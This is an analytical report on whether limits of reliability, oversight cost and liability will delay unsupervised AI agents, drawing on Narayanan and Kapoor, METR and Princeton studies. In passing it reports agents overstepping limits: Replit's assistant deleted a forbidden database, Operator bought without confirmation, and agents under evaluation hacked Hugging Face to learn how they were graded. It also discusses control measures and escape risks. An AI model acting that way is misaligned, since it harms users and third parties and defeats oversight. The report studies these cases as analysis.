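# Whether technical and economic limits will slow the release of autonomous AI agents

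## The claim and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A typical agent combines a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with a scaffold. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, defines a scaffold as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that lets a model act autonomously. The scaffold handles memory, access to tools and contact with the agent's surroundings. Claude Code, for instance, is the scaffold that turns the AI company Anthropic's models into coding agents. An agent's error can take effect directly, while a chatbot's error usually matters only if a person acts on it. If a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy, a person can still catch the mistake before any money moves,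 but an agent with access to the payment system may already have sent the wrong amount.

Agents already write software and answer customers, and some work for long stretches without help. People disagree about how soon companies will let them work unsupervised. Some researchers expect a long delay even after agents can do the work, because agents behave unpredictably, cost money to supervise, are hard to keep within their instructions and expose their owners to liability. Others reply that competition will push companies to release agents anyway, especially where third parties bear the losses.

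### Capability, reliability and controllability

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules and pays. Its capability is what it can do at least some of the time under good conditions, so a single correct refund is enough to show it. Its reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of when the task is repeated or conditions change. If it pays the right sum 499 times in 500 and pays twice the other time, it is capable of the task but not perfectly reliable. Its controllability is how far the shop and the developer can keep its actions within what they authorised, and stop or reverse those that go beyond it. This includes whether someone can halt the agent while it is making errors and whether the shop can recover the second payment.

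An agent can easily have one of these properties without the other. If a shop holds every refund for a day before paying it, its agent is controllable even if it is error-prone, because staff can cancel duplicates. A shop that pays refunds instantly may have an agent that makes errors a tenth as often, but no way to undo them.

The example is close to what researchers find in tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models through two sets of tasks, including a customer-service simulation in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers treat reliability as separate from capability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable within a narrower range of work. They divide reliability into behaving the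 same way on repeated runs, continuing to work when conditions change, recognising likely failure, and limiting the damage when failure occurs. The last component is close to controllability, but it concerns how bad the agent's own mistakes are, while controllability also includes what people can do about them.

Public demonstrations tend to establish only capability. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not made clear how many retries the agents needed. A buyer needs to know what the next run would produce, and one success is little evidence of that.

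A scope violation is an action outside what the agent was authorised to do. Rabanser and colleagues cite two from commercial products. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither case shows a lack of capability, since a capable agent can also delete a database or buy something online.

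### Stages of release

Developers and customers make several separate decisions before an agent works unsupervised. During research, the developer builds and tests the agent. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use it. A limited external release gives it to chosen partners or customers, and general availability opens it to anyone who accepts the terms. Customers then decide whether to adopt the agent and how much authority to delegate to it. Delegated authority means the actions a deployed agent may take without a person approving them first. For example, a shop that buys a refund agent but has a clerk approve every payment has adopted the agent and delegated almost no authority to it.

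This division is finer than the one in the academic argument. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use four stages: methods and capabilities, products and applications, early adoption, and adaptation. These are enough for a history of how a technology spreads through an economy, but they are too coarse for a question about release, because a developer can restrict an agent at one stage and not at another.

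Anthropic's Mythos model is an example. *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), an opinion piece in Persuasion, recounts that Anthropic found the model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and judged it too dangerous for the public. Anthropic withheld it from general release but used it internally and gave it to a consortium of partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that they could repair the flaws. Within weeks, unauthorised users had also gained access.

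A product can also be on open sale while its authority stays narrow. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan describes software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, someone or something writes the code, and people verify the result and answer for it. He argues that AI now writes most of the code, and that the human work before and after has grown to fill the time saved. Medicine is a milder case. A September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, a figure that includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These tools are mostly chatbots and transcription software rather than agents, but there is the same gap between having a system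 and letting it decide.

Release lag is the time between an agent becoming able to do a kind of work and being released, or allowed, to do it unsupervised. It includes both the developer's wait and the customer's, and one can be short while the other is long. The definition doesn't specify why people wait, so a long lag supports the claim about unreliable agents only with some evidence of the reason. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw little gain until they had redesigned their buildings and work around production lines, so fear of electricity explains little of that delay. The sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. This was partly because its training data included whether a physician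 had already prescribed antibiotics, which wouldn't have happened yet when the tool needed to make its prediction. Caution after a failure like that, by contrast, is a response to unreliability.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Both examples come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think rapid technical progress would not change that forecast much, because benefits and harms occur when people deploy a system, and the obstacles to deployment are mostly outside the system.

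Their case about agents starts from what they call the capability-reliability gap. A chess program can improve by losing to itself any number of times, because a lost game does no harm. Mistakes by an agent that books travel or serves customers can do harm, so its developers have to collect real-world experience more slowly, especially when the work is more consequential.

Narayanan and Kapoor next consider a future with far more advanced AI, in which people would spend more of their working time specifying tasks and overseeing the systems that carry them out. Because oversight is a bottleneck, companies would be constantly tempted to remove it and let AI run larger jobs from end to end. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this temptation but argue that removing oversight makes a system harder to understand and control, and that the added risk naturally discourages companies from giving up control.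 They expect this pressure to come mainly from the market, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", with regulation in support. They also expect trust to grow gradually, with systems having to perform reliably in less critical work long before an organisation let them make consequential decisions. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not be given further tasks.

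Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring a person to approve everything an agent does, at least for most uses. They argue that this destroys much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer ends up approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They put more hope in intermediate controls, including audits, live monitoring, automatic circuit breakers, giving agents only the access they need, and designs that make agents' actions reversible. Their argument implies a world with many agents, each with limited authority.

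Kapoor and Narayanan set out exceptions to their claim. The competitive benefits of AI might be so great that companies race to deploy it with inadequate control. A deployer might also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, for example if an agent that controls almost every consumer device caused a catastrophic loss of data. Even a small deployer could cause a disaster if its agent escaped and copied itself. They treat this as a problem of misalignment, meaning an AI system that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They exclude military AI from the analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. In their newsletter, they add that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, whereas the commercial check works on companies with something to lose.

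Critics have mostly objected to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, accepts that capability and reliability differ and that institutions absorb technology slowly. It objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show how different AI may be from electricity or how hard it will be to control. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the narrower question of release. Someone can think AI is unlike any earlier technology and still expect a shop to hesitate before giving an agent control of its payment system. *AI as Normal Technology* allows for this partial agreement, because its economic and safety arguments rest on largely different grounds and a reader can accept one without the other.

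### Five premises

Rebuilt as a claim about release, the argument needs five premises.

1. Unreliable agents cause losses large enough to matter. This is false if the remaining failures are so rare or so cheap that the value of the work easily covers them.
2. The losses fall on those who decide to release or deploy the agent. This is false if customers or bystanders carry most of the harm and the decider never compensates them.
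3. The deciders foresee the losses. This is false if they discover the failures only once the agent is at work, or if their tests make the failures look rarer or milder than they are.
4. No cheap fix removes the risk and keeps the autonomy. This is false if an inexpensive safeguard brings the losses down to a tolerable level while the agent goes on working unsupervised.
5. Rivals do not force the deciders' hand. This is false if a company that waits loses more to faster competitors than it would have lost to its own agent's failures.

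The conclusion needs every premise, and each may hold for one kind of work and fail for another. Narayanan and Kapoor do not defend all the premises equally. They say that companies have often raced to the bottom on safety when they could push the costs onto others. They propose regulation that makes companies bear those costs, with self-driving cars as their example. The premise about cheap fixes is the hardest to reconcile with their essay, which predicts a long delay but is also optimistic about control. If monitoring, access limits and reversible actions work as well as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, these safeguards could shorten the release lag, at least for agents whose mistakes a simple limit can contain.

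A later incident gives reason to doubt the premise about foresight. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conclude that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They judge that known control methods would have prevented the incident. If so, the cause was not a lack of technique, and OpenAI either misjudged the danger or gave it too little weight. Because the agents were still in testing, delaying their general release would not have protected anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies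 are liable for what their agents do. Their proposal amounts to making the second premise true by law, and it would be less necessary if the losses already fell reliably on those who make the decisions.

### When deployment pays

A small piece of accounting shows how the premises interact. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses deploys an agent on a task when

V − C − H − s·p·L > 0

V is the value of the completed task to the company, C is the cost of running the agent, and H is the cost of human oversight. The probability of a failure is p, and L is the total loss a failure causes, whoever suffers it. The loss share, s, is the fraction of L that falls on the party making the decision. This deployment condition was devised for this report. Narayanan and Kapoor do not use it, and companies seldom decide by such an exact rule.

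The following figures for the refund agent are invented. Each completed request is worth $4 to the shop, the agent costs $0.30 to run, and oversight costs $1, which leaves $2.70 before any failures. The agent fails once in 500 tasks.

| Loss per failure | Share the shop bears | Expected loss to the shop, per task | Left to the shop, per task | Net result for everyone, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
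| $600 | 100% | $1.20 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $50,000 | 100% | $100.00 | −$97.30 | −$97.30 |
| $50,000 | 2% | $2.00 | $0.70 | −$97.30 |

With a $600 loss, the shop deploys the agent and is right to do so. With a $50,000 loss, perhaps because the agent sometimes exposes customers' bank details while paying them, the shop doesn't deploy it, as the argument predicts. In the last row, the agent and its failures are the same, but outsiders bear 98% of the harm. The shop deploys the agent because it makes $0.70 a task, while outsiders lose $98 a task.

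If the shop bears the whole $50,000 loss, deployment pays only if the agent fails less than about once in 18,500 tasks, or 37 times less often than it does now. At the current failure rate, deployment pays if the shop's share of the loss falls below 2.7%. Engineers might need years to make the agent that reliable, while the shop might reduce its share of the loss in an afternoon with a contract clause, provided a court upholds it.

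A cheap fix can change the other terms. If ordinary software keeps customers' bank details out of the agent's reach, and the worst remaining failure costs $600, the second row becomes the same as the first and the agent needs no extra reliability. In this example, any additional human review that costs more than $2.70 a task uses up the whole margin, even if it catches every error.

Competition lowers the zero on the right-hand side, which assumes that doing nothing costs nothing. If a shop without an agent loses customers worth $3 a task to a rival with one, the threshold falls to −$3, and the shop will deploy even an agent that loses money, as long as it loses less than $3 a task.

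The condition treats p and L as known, but the deciders have only estimates. It also treats failures as separate events, though one fault in a refund agent may repeat across every order in a night until somebody stops it, so poor controllability increases L. Finally, it leaves out that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Once a loss exceeds the company's assets, the company bears less than 100% of it, whatever its legal liability. This is the exception for very large deployers, expressed in the condition's terms.

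The symbols also have different values for developers and customers. If a developer charges the shop a few cents per refund and the contract makes the shop liable for payment errors, the developer gains little on each task but bears almost none of the loss. It can then profit from putting the agent on general sale even though the shop would be foolish to run it without a clerk.

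## Why a capable agent can still be too unreliable to release

The argument's first premise is that unreliable agents cause losses large enough to matter. Even an agent that gets nearly every step right can be unreliable, because errors compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the work, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% a step, it completes 90% of such jobs, though both agents would look almost perfect on a single step.

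This arithmetic assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake and that each step fails independently of the others. An agent that notices a wrong total and corrects it will do better than 37%. So will an agent whose mistakes are concentrated in a few jobs, because more of the other jobs will then be free of errors. Testing is needed to show how far real agents depart from this estimate, and much of the public evidence comes from one organisation's tests.

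### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the work is, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

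Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of why success falls on longer tasks. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon acts as the agent's half-life. If T50 is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

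S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance of finishing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of finishing both. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives

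t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The horizon is multiplied by 0.32 for 80% success and by 0.0145 for 99%. An agent with a 16-hour horizon, or two working days, could manage tasks of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the tasks by a factor of roughly ten, so at 99.9% the same agent could manage tasks of less than a minute and a half. On this model, a company that needs 99 good results in 100 should expect to use an agent advertised for two-day tasks only for tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

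### The model against METR's figures

METR publishes horizons at 80% as well as 50%, which allows a check.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

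The constant-failure-rate model overestimates the 80% horizon every time, and by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also reports shorter 80% horizons than the model predicts. They are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies about three times.

Some of the prediction error for Opus 4.5 may be noise, because the original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, and got tighter estimates for recent models. Even the larger suite has too few difficult tasks for the strongest agents, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is therefore given only as "at least 16 hours". If the true figure is higher, the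 half-life model overestimates Mythos Preview's 80% horizon by even more than the table shows.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines last and patients survive. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the half-life model. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the opening minutes is increasingly likely to finish. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The best models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people in METR's tests had a k of about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his constant-rate model.

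With the 50% horizon held fixed, the lower k in this correction means better results on very long tasks but worse results on short ones. A company deciding whether to release an agent would look for 99% reliability on short tasks, and the corrected curve puts that standard further away than Ord first thought.

Ord had already suggested another explanation for the steeper drop in a 2025 footnote. Tasks that take people the same time may differ in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, yet over the whole set its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, where the half-life model would predict 31. This happens because the hard tasks lower the average success rate at short durations, while the easy ones keep it up at long durations.

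In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a horizon curve cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a curve of the usual shape fits agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to estimate how the rate changes. For five frontier models on METR's original suite, the estimates were hard to reconcile with a falling rate. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao lists several assumptions that the data cannot verify, so it remains unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

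### Whether the failures are random

An agent's failures are less random than the half-life model implies if some tasks are beyond its abilities, and METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that some are. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and varies from run to run on the rest.

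Two other analyses that Zhao cites agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Merlet Echavarría measured how much the 50% horizon shrinks when an agent must succeed four times in a row. It shrank by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas it would have shrunk by a factor of four if the failure rate were constant and the tasks equally hard.

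Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, a company can give those tasks to people and the rest to the agent. It can't do this if the agent fails just as often but unpredictably. The company also has to know which tasks the agent fails on, since a failure that recurs every time can still surprise the company the first time the agent meets that kind of task.

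In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 tasks as support staff at a simulated shop for computer parts. They work for Surge AI, which built the test environment and has an interest in showing that agents still need such environments. The best model of late 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Weak models misused the tools, while strong ones mostly failed when they had to infer something nobody had stated. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, when she was only identifying herself. Several other models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as one word, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Both errors are easy to explain afterwards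 and would probably recur, but a shop manager listing tasks to keep from the agent would be unlikely to have thought of them.

A company could manage without such a list if the agent recognised when it was likely to fail. The Princeton group measures this by asking agents how confident they are in each finished task. An agent scores 1 if it is always more confident about its successes than about its failures, and guessing would score 0.5. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard that extends the study by Rabanser and colleagues, 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the agent that is most accurate at the tasks scores 0.54.

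### Reliability against accuracy

For the February 2026 version of the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and late 2025. They used the customer-service simulation and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. They ran every task five times under the same conditions, turning off the models' adjustable randomness where the developer allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail one time in five, and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

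Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and almost zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They coped well with broken tools but poorly with rephrased requests, which is a problem for software meant to deal with the public. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

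The group later tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Princeton University, all four were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but their reliability did not improve to match, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than the model before it. The tracker has no results for the GPT-6 generation or for Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers corrected a mistake in their measure of consistency. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs of a task scored zero under the old formula and scores 0.36 under the new one. They report that the general trend held after the correction.

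The reliability score starts high and has little room to rise, which limits what the finding shows. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. A buyer would notice far more improvement between those two agents than their consistency scores suggest. Many models are also close to the maximum score for robustness. Compliance with rules, which the overall score leaves out, has improved a great deal. The least accurate agent broke a rule in a third of its tasks and the most accurate in about 1%. The study is therefore better evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability than that agents have stopped becoming more dependable.

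Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They grant that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep devising harder tests. They add that the same agent can be reliable enough for one use and not for another. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but an unacceptable replacement for that person. This explains how coding assistants spread despite their errors. It also means that unreliability affects how much authority customers give an agent much more than it affects whether the developer sells it.

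### How long the gap might last

The main objection to the premise is that reliability improves too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it has not measured them. If they do, the success rate on any given task rises from 50% to 99% after a fixed number of doublings, about six in the half-life model. Ord estimated that this would take around four years at METR's seven-month doubling time. It would take two years if horizons doubled every four months.

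The same reasoning gives a date for an agent that could be trusted with a full day's work. The half-life model implies that Mythos Preview has a 14-minute horizon at 99% reliability. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, or some 20 months at four months each. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, so the agent would arrive around the start of 2028.

This calculation assumes that the four-month pace continues; at a seven-month pace, the wait is three years. It also assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, that a company's work resembles METR's tasks, and that 99% is good enough. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and that agents do worse on messier work. The starting point is even less certain, because it depends on which curve describes the failures. The table shows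 three curves applied to a 16-hour horizon at 50%: Ord's, the log-logistic curve that METR uses, and Hamilton's with k at 0.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Months until the 99% horizon is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 20 |
| Log-logistic, fitted to Mythos Preview's 80% horizon | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 27 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 s | 37 |

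The second and third curves fit METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that they nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and diverge beyond that range. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% success, a level much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR declines to publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

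A 99% success rate may also be too high a bar, since people fail long tasks too. By Ord's reading of METR's data, the human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over a fifth of the time on tasks of 12 hours. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that, because people also fail more on longer tasks, horizons at a fixed success rate probably understate how fast agents are approaching human performance. The argument has some merit, since a company choosing between an agent and an employee has no reason to demand more of the agent. But METR's testers came to each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often an experienced clerk would fail at familiar work.

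Recent figures also show quick improvement, though they come from the developer, OpenAI. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports the error rate of GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software, on internal prompts designed to induce errors. When the model spends little computation on reasoning, the rate is 16.7%, down from 53.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort it is 4.3%, down 18 percentage points. Ordinary customers should see fewer errors than on these deliberately difficult prompts, but the figures don't show how many fewer. OpenAI suggests using Terra to read incoming invoices and enter them into accounting software, and the remaining errors evidently didn't stop it from releasing the model to all paying tiers from Plus upwards.

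### Small errors and large ones

Nearly all of these measurements count failures but not the loss from each one. That is good enough when errors are frequent and the loss from each is small. If an invoice agent puts one bill in 50 under the wrong heading and a correction takes two minutes, a company can learn the error rate from a month's trial and decide whether the agent is still worth using. The loss per failure (L in the deployment condition) is small, and the company can estimate the probability of failure (p) directly.

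Rare but expensive failures are hard to see in an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason. They argue that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% shouldn't earn a high mark just because the harm is rare. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are, counting a minor breach as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 10% of its tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits a severe breach in 1% scores 0.99 and looks safer. If the minor breach costs $5 and the severe one $50,000, the first agent loses an average of 50 cents a task and the second loses $500.

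Tests of ordinary size can't find such failures either. The Princeton customer-service test runs each of its 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs per model. If a model had completed all 130 without a severe failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule that n clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/n. The real uncertainty is greater, because repeating the same 26 tasks reveals little about how the model would do on others. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing rival failure curves at rates near one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a standard nobody could verify by running an agent and counting its failures.

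Testers can look for dangerous behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. Rabanser and colleagues reviewed the Replit and Operator incidents, along with a New York City chatbot that gave ten journalists differing and incorrect answers to the same question. They concluded that their tests could have exposed each weakness before release. This is convincing for the chatbot, since asking it the same question ten times would have been enough. It is less convincing for Replit's deleted database, because a tester would have had to think of a situation in which the agent might ignore an explicit ban.

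The refund shop faces the same difficulty if it bears the full $50,000 loss. To be reasonably confident from testing alone that its agent beats the break-even rate of one failure in 18,500 tasks, the shop would need about 55,000 runs without a failure, on requests like those its customers will send. It would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model. Few shops will do this. Cautious owners will keep the agent away from the bank details, and less cautious ones will conclude that it is safe after a few hundred successful runs.

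## What it costs to run and check an agent

If a company can't confirm through testing that an agent is safe, it can pay someone to check the agent's work. In the deployment condition, this raises the cost of human oversight (H) to reduce the expected loss. The company also pays to run the agent (C), and either cost can make a capable agent not worth using.

### Oversight policies

An oversight policy specifies which of an agent's actions or results a person must check. Under the strictest policy, a person approves every action before it takes effect, so a clerk at the refund shop would check each payment before the agent could send it. Under a looser policy, the clerk reviews only selected results, such as refunds above $200 or those the agent was unsure about. The loosest policy lets the agent work on its own while a person or a program monitors it and can stop it, for instance if it pays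 out twice the usual amount in an hour.

If staff approve every action, the cost grows with the amount of work the agent does. Selective review is cheaper, but it misses errors in the actions no one checks. Monitoring costs about the same for a hundred refunds as for ten thousand, but the agent can do damage before anyone reacts. A shop might accept that risk for duplicate payments, which it can recover, but not for leaked bank details.

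Full approval is worth paying for only if it catches enough errors. Suppose a clerk on $30 an hour spends two minutes on each refund, which adds $1 a task to the costs in the earlier example. If one task in 500 fails and each failure costs $600, the expected loss is $1.20 a task, so the check pays for itself only if the clerk catches more than five in six failures. If each failure costs the shop $50,000 instead, the agent is worth running only if the clerk catches more than 98% of them, while reviewing 499 good refunds for every bad one.

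### Choosing the cheapest policy that works

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure companies could use to choose between these policies by measurement. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

The company first defines success for a job, which may include following the right process as well as reaching the right answer. It runs the agent on representative cases and records which runs succeed, along with anything that could help decide which results to review, such as the agent's stated confidence. Using some of the cases, it looks for the cheapest oversight policy under which the agent and its reviewers together reach a target success rate. It then tests that policy, without changing it, on cases it has held back. The policy qualifies only if the entire margin of error around the measured success rate is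 above the target.

When people review finished results, the combined success rate is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·q

Here c is the share of results the company accepts without review, a is the agent's success rate on those results, and q is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. If every review costs the same, the company spends least by choosing the highest c that still meets the target. It helps if the agent can flag results that are likely to be wrong, because sending those to people raises a above the agent's overall accuracy.

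Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, give one of four verdicts and state its confidence as a percentage. The researchers treated verdicts below a confidence threshold as if they had gone to a human reviewer. Instead of having anyone carry out these reviews, they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

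Without help, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The table compares them with three other systems. The table's confidence score is the same kind of measure as the Princeton group's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| System | Accuracy alone | Confidence score | Human review needed for 76% | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it qualifies |
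|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |

To guard against luck, the researchers chose each policy to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, five points above the target. If they had picked cases for review at random, the formula implies that just under half would have needed review with either Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4. Using the model's confidence to pick them cut the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and the confidence score were almost unrelated, so a buyer can't infer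 one from the other.

The exact share of cases that people must review depends partly on which thresholds each system makes available. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a better confidence score, yet people had to review 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. This was because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to people than the target required. The ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 could also change at another target.

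A 76% target is very modest, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong and three of the systems came within half a point of it with no review. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, mostly because of the assumptions. The five-point margin raises the requirement to 90%, which is also the reviewers' assumed success rate, so leaving any cases to a less accurate agent brings the overall rate below the requirement.

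Better reviewers would help, but they can't correct errors in audits they don't check. No system was right more than 83.7% of the time on the half of audits where it was most confident. If infallible reviewers handled the other half, the combined success rate would be at most about 92%. A hospital that wanted 95% would have to pay people to check most of the audits.

### Whether review is the bottleneck

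The best evidence on checking AI's work in a real business comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

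The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared developers before and after they began using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and attributed an increase of roughly 1.5 times to AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

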